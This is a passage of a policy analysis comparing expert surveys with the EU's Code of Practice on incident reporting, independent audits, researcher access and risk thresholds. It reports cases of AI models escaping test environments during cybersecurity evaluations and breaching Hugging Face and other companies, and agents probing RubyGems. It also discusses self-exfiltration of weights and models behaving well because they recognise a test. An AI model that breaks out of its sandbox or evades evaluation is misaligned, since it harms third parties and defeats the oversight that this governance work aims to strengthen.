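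A later group of forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many novices with AI would complete a set of laboratory tasks. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, several with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction of 77 forecasters was that 27% of the group with AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

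The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but the result is some reason to doubt that deep knowledge of a field makes someone good at predicting how AI will change it. The 2024 survey did not select its respondents for forecasting skill either.

These errors also affect the estimated value of safeguards. If models give novices little practical help, safeguards on models can remove little extra risk. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected AI to become more useful in the laboratory, and the trial tested models from summer 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

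### A European panel on enforcement

A safeguard also has to be adopted and enforced before it can reduce risk. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European experts about adoption and enforcement between April and June 2024, shortly before the survey of 76. They used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements about policy instead of settling them. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most participants were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and NGOs, and only three came from industry.

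In the first round, participants rated statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for how desirable they were and once for how probable. Some of the average scores were:

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar ways to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
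| The AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap", meaning that the experts thought some of the policies they most wanted were among the least likely to happen. Subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless because the two scales measure different things, but the scores still show that the experts were generally pessimistic.

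The 2024 survey assumed a competent regulator. A few months earlier, this panel had rated whether the EU would get a strong one in the AI Office, and its average answer was barely above neutral.

In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changed. Resources for the AI Office and national authorities ranked first, with 12 of the 18 respondents (67%) considering them very important. Only 28% said the same of updating the rules through secondary legislation, and 33% said so of a technology-neutral definition of AI. The researchers conclude that lasting regulation depends more on enforcement than on the law's technical details or scope. The sample was small, and the question was about adaptability rather than risk reduction.

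About 80% of the panel also disagreed with the statement that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice for general-purpose AI. One participant said that model providers in the UK had promised early access for testing and then failed to give it. Drafting of the Code had not yet begun, so the panel was not judging it. The statement also grouped three different instruments together as self-regulation, whereas the Code helps companies meet legally binding duties.

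The participants in the 2024 survey's pilot workshop, held at an AI safety conference, wanted outsiders to oversee providers. This panel had quite different concerns, but it too wanted binding rules and a regulator able to enforce them. When its members chose up to three main risks to democratic societies, 55% picked the concentration of power in AI companies and 41% picked bias and discrimination, but only 23% picked the safety and security of advanced systems.

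## Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information

Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the highest agreement rates of any measure in the 2024 survey, between 70% and 91% depending on the risk. Providers would report harmful incidents and near misses, and pass on what they know about cyber threats, to governments and others who could act on it. The measure works mostly after something has gone wrong. The AI Act already required some incident reporting when the experts answered, so the drafters of the Code mainly had to decide how far that reporting should go.

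### What the experts rated

Uuk and colleagues described the measure in one sentence, which covers four sorts of information (the examples are invented):

- concrete harms, such as an injury caused by a chatbot's medical advice
- near misses, such as an AI agent that starts to delete a hospital's records before someone stops it
- cyber threat intelligence, meaning information about who attacks AI companies or misuses their models, and how
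- security incident reports, for instance about stolen model weights

An expert who valued only one part of the measure could still agree with the measure as a whole, so the rating doesn't show whether respondents would have accepted a rule limited to serious harms, which is close to what the EU adopted.

The description is also vague about who should receive the reports. It mentions "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments", and at least one respondent thought other AI companies should receive the information too. A government can investigate or impose rules, but another company may be running the same vulnerable software and could fix it the same day.

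### The aviation precedent

Several experts compared the measure to incident reporting in aviation. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports of hazards and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. EU law requires pilots and other aviation staff to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, even if nobody was hurt.

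Multiple respondents said that AI companies should likewise report near misses, and do so quickly. Near misses are most useful where disasters are rare. Suppose that ten providers each have one serious incident every two years, and 20 near misses for every serious incident. A regulator who hears only about serious incidents receives

10 × 0.5 = 5 reports a year

while near misses add another 100. If several companies share a fault, it will probably show up much sooner among 105 reports than among five.

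The experts also asked for clear procedures and incentives to report. A company that reports a failure risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a fine, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Aviation deals with this problem through confidentiality and partial immunity. The survey's respondents could largely ignore it because they were told to assume a legal duty and a competent regulator, which may have raised their ratings.

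### What the experts doubted

One expert warned of information overload. A regulator can read 105 reports a year, but if "near miss" is defined loosely, chatbots with hundreds of millions of users could generate far more reports than anyone could investigate.

Others thought a reportable incident would be hard to define for some risks, and some expected less benefit for bias and democratic processes than for CBRN risks and critical infrastructure. One respondent thought reporting would suit discrete harms better than cumulative ones. If a recruitment tool rejects slightly more women than it should, it may harm thousands of people, but no single rejection looks like an incident. Researchers could find the pattern by comparing many decisions, but a reporting system triggered by alarming events might never detect it.

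Incident reports involving weapons of mass destruction may include dangerous details. An account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help another attacker as well as the regulator, so one expert called for balancing transparency with national security. A couple of experts added that reporting was not enough without measures to prevent harm.

### From the first draft to the final Code

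Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) devoted Measure 18 to serious incident reporting. The chairs called the draft "light in detail" and planned to add narrower sub-measures and performance indicators later. In a separate general principle, they encouraged providers to share safety infrastructure and good practices with one another.

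The second draft, in December 2024, kept the reporting duty and made more use of performance indicators. The chairs dropped the indicators from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Reporting serious incidents was one of that draft's 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final Code has ten such commitments, and incident reporting is the ninth.

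In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, replaced "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
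| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to a place outside its developer's control. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it has only reasonable grounds to suspect that the model contributed to the harm. The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

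The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report them.

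The Act's definition of a serious incident causes more trouble than the deadlines. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that industry has broadly criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act doesn't list them among its harms. Signatories to the Code have promised to report serious breaches anyway, but a company that hasn't signed could argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the listed harms.

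The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (MLex, 2025). The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason not to report, but it protects companies much less than aviation's partial immunity does, because the Commission can still use what it learns to open an investigation.

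### Near misses and sharing between companies

Near misses have only a minor place in the final Code. When a company reports a serious incident, it should also describe any related patterns from its monitoring of the released model, which can include data on near misses. Companies don't have to report a near miss if no serious incident follows. The AI Office is therefore likely to learn about near misses after a serious incident that earlier reports might have helped prevent.

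A threshold of serious harm protects the AI Office from the overload that one expert feared, and there may be other ways to collect reports of incidents below it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, considers voluntary channels and near-miss reports alongside mandatory thresholds. It also found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. The EU's drafters so had little experience with AI incident reporting to learn from, although they could have borrowed more from aviation.

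Commitment 9 doesn't require a company to warn its competitors or share threat intelligence, though some of this happens voluntarily. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how much information the members exchange, and a company outside the group may receive none of it.

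### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future ones may not be.

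A cyberattack on another company falls under the Code's five-day deadline, and damage to the victim's systems could count as serious harm to property under the Act. It is less clear whether the reporting duty applies to a model that a company is still testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, attributes this uncertainty to the Act's exclusion of models still in research before release. If such a model attacks someone, its developer could argue that it was not a general-purpose AI model under the Act and that the incident therefore did not have to be reported.

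One answer to this argument is that Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle, including development. But the Code only shows how to comply with the Act and can't extend the legal duty to models that the Act excludes. A signatory might still accept the wider reading, but a company that hasn't signed the Code could insist on the narrower one.

Whether an incident is reportable may then depend on which models took part. The research model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was not the only model involved. A company could hardly rely on the exclusion if a released model had helped carry out an attack. The exclusion would be a much better defence if an attack involved only research models, even though the victim might suffer the same damage. This seems a poor way to decide which incidents a regulator is told about, especially as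 companies often test their most capable models long before release.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details, treating the companies as part of the exercise.

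### The incidents that OpenAI did not report

Two less serious cases show how much reporting depends on how a company interprets "serious". In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

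The Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but a spokesperson confirmed that the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty rather narrowly.

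That reading may be lawful. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the agents caused no serious harm. If the researchers are right but the attempts failed, it was a near miss, and the final Code doesn't require companies to report a near miss by itself. The Code would clearly have required a report only if an attack had succeeded and had serious consequences. But if OpenAI had reported the incident in May, the AI Office would have learned, some two months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company's agents were acting on outside systems in unexpected ways. We can't know whether the AI Office would have acted on the warning, but the survey's respondents hoped to get this kind of early signal from near misses.

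The case also shows why the Code asks companies to accept reports from outsiders. The incident became public only when independent researchers disclosed it, four months after it happened. Within days, OpenAI revealed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

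### The Commission's investigations

The AI Office can also ask for information that a company has not volunteered. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) describes the first formal requests, which the office sent to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. According to Huxiu, more than 30 companies received them. These requests usefully supplement reports, but the AI Office has to know, or at least suspect, what to ask about.

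In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc takes this account from a Bloomberg report of 4 December, which cites people familiar with the matter.

The formal investigations that the Commission is reportedly preparing may concern risk assessment rather than incident reporting. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be a separate violation of Article 55. A company can therefore report an incident on time and still face a fine for what the incident reveals. The lawyers' dispute over the Act's reach, reported in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), could also matter here.

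The Commission has good reason to investigate a serious breach, whoever disclosed it. But if it first investigates the companies that speak openly, others may conclude that it is safer to classify a doubtful case as not serious. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. Staying silent is also risky, because outsiders may discover the incident and the Commission can fine a provider for failing to report a serious one. But there is no such penalty for failing to report near misses, and a company has little to gain from reporting them beyond goodwill.

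## Independent audits and outside access to models

Audits before release are meant to find dangers while the provider can still fix them. Almost two-thirds of the experts in the 2024 survey included independent audits in their preferred combination of ten measures, more than chose any other measure. The final Code also requires outside evaluation, but the provider appoints the evaluator, judges whether an exception applies and decides whether to release the model.

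### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Uuk and colleagues asked about four measures that people often lump together as "auditing". Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon:

- In a third-party audit before release, outside testers judge the model itself. They can fine-tune it (train it further), for instance to see whether a little extra training brings back knowledge that the company taught it to withhold.
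- In an external assessment of the testing procedure, an outside firm might find that the company's own testers gave up too early or knew too little biology.
- With vetted researcher access, public-interest researchers can safely ask the model questions that the provider's terms of service might otherwise ban.
- With advanced access, researchers can also study the model's internals and training data, or keep working with a fixed version so that others can repeat their experiments.

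The two kinds of researcher access did better when the experts rated measures one by one than when they chose ten, perhaps because such access overlaps with audits. But the survey was long and complex, and Uuk and colleagues warn that such differences may reflect only inconsistent answers.

### What the experts hoped for and doubted

The main argument for outside evaluators was their independence. Experts expected them to be less biased than internal teams and to catch problems those teams miss, especially through red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would.

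A second team helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Take some invented figures: the company's tests catch 70% of dangerous flaws, and an auditor's tests catch 60%. If the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the company's, the two teams together miss only

0.3 × 0.4 = 12%

of the flaws, compared with 30% for the company alone. If the auditor merely repeats some of the company's tests, the two together still miss 30%.

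The experts complained that many risks had no standard evaluation methods, which means two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Standard methods would make verdicts comparable, but every auditor may then have the same blind spots, and companies can prepare for the test. The final Code partly addresses these problems by requiring some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

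Multiple experts doubted that evaluation firms had the necessary skills, particularly for CBRN risks, where testers need to understand both weapons and language models. Several preferred independent specialists to governments, which they thought lacked AI expertise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. Both views may be right, since a government could be the best judge of whether a model helps with nerve agents but still be poor at judging whether it discriminates against job applicants.

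One respondent expected a commercial sector similar to financial auditing to emerge. But companies pay their own financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts for years while also earning large consulting fees from the company. The experts' fear of "rubber stamps" comes from this kind of conflict.

Even an honest audit achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. One participant in the 2024 pilot thought audits would be powerful only if someone had defined acceptable risk and would keep models that failed the audit off the market.

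Audits before release also suit some risks better than others. An auditor can check whether a model gives working instructions for a poison, but it is much harder to test in advance whether the model will damage public debate, because that depends on how millions of people use it over several years. In their comments, one expert listed bias among the well-defined risks for which audits may be most useful, while others said that auditors might struggle to identify it. An auditor can test for bias by giving the model identical CVs under different names, but cannot try every setting in which an employer might use it.

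Researcher access could fill some of these gaps, since it can continue after release and involve far more people. Some experts thought it especially useful for finding bias because minority groups could test models without high costs. But someone has to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, and wider access makes leaks more likely. One expert feared that companies would use advanced access for "safety-washing", or looking responsible without becoming safer.

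Several experts also thought researchers were too limited if they could only send the model questions and read its answers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks, and discuss how providers could grant such access securely. For example, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, evaluators might be able to detect this only by examining its internals.

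### From the first draft to the final rule

Article 55 does not mention outside auditors, so the Code's drafters had to decide whether to require them. The first draft, from November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. The draft named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers.

Opposition from industry grew during the drafting. After the third draft came out in March 2025, interface, a European think tank, called mandatory outside assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the process. It defended the measure by comparing models to syringes and boilers, since EU law already requires outside checks on many medical devices and pressure vessels.

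The measure, as interface described it, combined an independent review of the provider's risk management with a series of tests on the model. In the final Code, by Samwald and colleagues, the rule on external evaluators covers only the tests. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to running their own tests. The rule applies to each systemic risk separately, so a provider may need virologists for one risk and hackers for another.

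Evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. In return, the provider must give them adequate resources, including:

- access to the model, which may extend to its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text), its gradients (which indicate how small changes to the model would alter its output) and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer)
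- access to the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is

Access to the version with the fewest safeguards matters because evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards. The provider is also not allowed to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, because it could otherwise learn what the evaluators look for and train the model to pass.

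On paper, the Code provides for more access than the survey asked experts to consider. The survey described auditors having fine-tuning access "or further appropriate technical means", with no mention of time or computing power. The Code's list of access types omits fine-tuning, but the same appendix names it as a way to bring out a model's full capabilities, so an evaluator has a good argument for requesting it. The Code grants the deeper forms of access only "as appropriate" and tells providers to consider the security risks, so a provider and an evaluator could easily disagree about what is appropriate.

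### When a provider can do without an outside evaluator

A provider can skip outside evaluation of a model for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the provider must have no other reason to expect a material increase in the risk.

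The reference model can be one that has completed the Code's full risk assessment. It can also be any model released before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A provider can therefore skip outside testing of a new model by using a reference model that no outsider has tested. By late 2026, the option to use a pre-Code model probably helps mainly with smaller and cheaper models, because the leading ones are far more capable than anything released before July 2025. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

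The other exception applies when a provider looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The provider must start its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A legal exemption now covers the shortage of qualified auditors that worried the experts. This is understandable, since a small company should not have to abandon a model because every evaluator is busy. But a provider that wants to avoid scrutiny could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office would have to check the terms as well as whether the provider had searched.

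Another gap is that outsiders may never evaluate a model that stays inside the company. The Code requires the full assessment, with outside evaluators, at least before a model goes on the market, but during development providers can use lighter tests that need not follow the rules on external evaluation. Those rules would probably not have applied to the internal research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

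### What happens to the findings

The Code gives outside evaluators no veto over a release. In its Model Report to the AI Office, the provider must explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision, and attach their reports as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The provider can release a model that an evaluator considers dangerous if it has determined that the risk is acceptable and can justify this to the AI Office. The survey's definition covered this arrangement, because it allowed auditors to provide only "input to a judgement". Unless the Commission intervenes, this arrangement is still weaker than what the pilot participant wanted.

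The Code also includes a form of researcher access. After a model's release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing findings. Evaluators have this protection if they meet conditions such as not misusing personal data, endangering the public or threatening anyone with what they find. Providers can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt from these access rules too.

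The four measures from the survey compare with the final Code as follows:

| What the experts rated | Closest rule in the final Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Audit before release | Independent evaluation before release | Exceptions for similarly safe models and failed searches |
| Check of the company's own testing | None in the rules on external evaluators | The AI Office receives test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
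| Basic researcher access | Free access and protection from retaliation after release | The provider sets the selection criteria |
| Deeper access to the model | Activations, gradients and training data for evaluators before release, where appropriate | After release, the guaranteed access does not include internals or training data |

The respondents could also assume that the law required outside evaluators, but a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, can try to satisfy Article 55 without them.

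### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some outside scrutiny happens under private agreements. The best-documented recent example is the work at Anthropic of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing.

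Three METR researchers examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to METR, the company's feedback didn't change any of the conclusions.

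The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. This reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

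The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues had only quite shallow access, but these examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the survey's terms, the review was closer to a check of the company's own testing than to an audit of the model. It is also some evidence against the worry that outside reviewers will simply approve a company's work, because METR criticised Anthropic in public even though the company could have stopped it. In May, METR (2026) had also found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the text. But a veto can do harm even when a company does not use it, because reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism.

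METR's access depended on each agreement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared unredacted drafts and additional non-public evidence, more than the October 2026 reviewers received. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Respondents to the 2024 survey had proposed a similar measure, embedding monitors inside AI companies. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that it can show the material to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

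The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose these redactions. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

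Deeper access made METR better informed, but everyone else had to rely more on its judgement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it. The AI Office could in principle examine such evidence on the public's behalf.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The pilot examined models before public release, when the Code does not require outside evaluators, and it included a company that has not signed the Code. But participation was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have declined.

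Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If they keep that promise, demand for qualified people will grow, and more providers may be able to tell the AI Office truthfully that they could not find any.

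## Risk assessment before release and thresholds for stopping

Before releasing a model, a company can estimate how much harm the model might do and compare that estimate with a limit set in advance. In the 2024 survey, agreement that assessing risk before release would work ranged from 70% to 86% across the four risks. For thresholds that would force a company to stop, agreement ranged from 51% to 78%. The two measures depend on each other, because a company can explain away any result if it has no limit, and a limit only works if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. The final Code includes both measures but lets each company set its own limits.

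### Assessing a model before release

The assessment that Uuk and colleagues described would draw on specialists in the relevant field and account for "post-training enhancements", such as giving the model a web browser or better instructions. People often find ways to improve a model's performance after its release. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack in a chat window may be able to plan one if it has hacking tools and a hundred attempts.

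Multiple experts valued being able to address risks before anyone outside the company could use the model. Their doubts were mostly about who would assess the risks. Several said that a company's own staff might favour release because of the company's conflict of interest. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because testers decide how hard to look for a dangerous capability, and a team with a launch date to meet may stop at the first reassuring result.

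Several experts also pointed out that nobody can predict every risk, especially new or fast-changing ones. As with audits, they expected better results for CBRN risks and critical infrastructure than for diffuse effects on democratic processes. Individual experts worried about dangerous models passing the tests and about companies treating the assessment as a formality. Some wanted companies to keep monitoring and reassessing their models after release.

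### Assessing a model before training

Risks can also be assessed before training, using a forecast of what the planned model will be able to do. At that point the company has not yet spent most of the money and can still change the design or drop the project. Several experts thought this would help guide responsible decisions, and some considered it more effective than assessing a model after release.

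The weak point is the forecast. Researchers can predict some features of a large model from smaller ones with scaling laws, which have roughly this form:

error ≈ *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C is* the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to data from the smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the error by about 11%. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text on average, and researchers cannot tell from it whether the model will be able to guide a novice through growing a virus.

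Multiple experts doubted that anyone could forecast such capabilities accurately, and some said the methods were not yet mature enough. Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility, though, and no more than 9% marked any one of the 27 measures as not feasible. Some suggested using small models to improve the forecasts. Others wanted economists and social scientists to take part, since predicting a model's effects on society requires more than predicting its capabilities.

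Several experts also feared that assessments before training might slow innovation, or that a company could use a reassuring assessment to justify training a dangerous model. Some thought the costs would favour large firms with big compliance budgets.

### Thresholds for stopping

Under the survey's "intolerable risk thresholds" mitigation, companies would prepare technically, legally and organisationally to halt immediately if a model crossed a red line set by a standards body or regulator.

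It matters that someone other than the company sets the limit. A company that has just paid for an expensive training run has a strong incentive to decide that the limit was too cautious. If the company also sets the limit, it can choose one just beyond what its next model is likely to do.

Experts thought thresholds would help most with CBRN and infrastructure risks. A regulator could, for instance, ban models that enable people without laboratory training to produce a particular toxin. Such a rule is much harder to write for bias or harm to democratic processes. Nearly every model trained on human writing has some bias, and it is not obvious how much should lead a company to switch the model off. An effect on elections may be measurable only long after release, if at all.

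Multiple experts also doubted that companies under competitive pressure would stop. This objection is surprising because the experts had been told to assume a legal duty and a competent regulator, so every competitor in the same market would face the same rule. Perhaps they were thinking of rivals in other countries. They may also have expected companies to avoid looking closely for evidence that they had crossed a threshold.

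Individual experts raised two further problems. Developers of open-source models cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Also, the best systems for attack might be the best for defence, so a red line on hacking skills could deprive defenders of a useful tool. Several experts wanted thresholds to change as knowledge about AI risks improves. That seems sensible, but making thresholds easy to update also makes them easier to weaken.

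### What 166 experts thought about thresholds

A larger survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), examined thresholds in much more detail. It asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, and 116 completed the survey. Most of those invited belonged to the expert network of OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The researchers also ran a public consultation from July to October, which drew 45 participants.

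About 22% of the experts who gave their sector worked in the private sector, compared with 8% from industry in the survey of 76. The two groups overlapped slightly, with at least four people named in both lists of participants.

The survey distinguished four types of threshold. The examples in this table are only illustrations, and the scores show average agreement that such thresholds should exist:

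| Type | What it is based on | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A capability and the safeguards adequate for it | The model can help a novice grow a virus, so it needs strict filters | 1.13 |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | More than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of 1,000 deaths | 1.07 |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | The model can copy itself without human approval | 1.01 |
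| Training compute threshold | The computation used in training | 10²⁵ floating-point operations, as in the AI Act | 0.28 |

The experts were more divided over whether to have compute thresholds than over any other statement. Private-sector participants tended to disagree with using compute to identify models that need further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to agree (0.79). But participants widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), because it is an imperfect proxy. The AI Act is mostly consistent with this view, since crossing its compute threshold brings extra duties, not a ban. The threshold may still cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of that part of the Code said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that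 hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

Opinions on who should set thresholds were much clearer:

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
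| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The idea of leaving thresholds to companies alone scored lowest of all 98 statements. Participants strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies might downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them (1.44). They wanted outsiders, preferably accredited third parties (1.28), to be able to verify whether a model had exceeded a threshold (1.56, the highest score in the survey).

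The experts strongly supported further scrutiny before deployment if a model exceeded a risk threshold (1.49). They gave somewhat less support to pausing development and deployment if a model crossed a red line (1.27), and less still to pausing when a model exceeded a capability threshold and the company had no adequate safeguards (0.83). The average rating was exactly zero for a statement that exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically rule out deployment because current risk estimates are unreliable. Participants agreed elsewhere that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking (1.23).

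On timing, they favoured checks before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30). They gave only weak support to checks before training (0.46), which fits the doubts about forecasting in the survey of 76.

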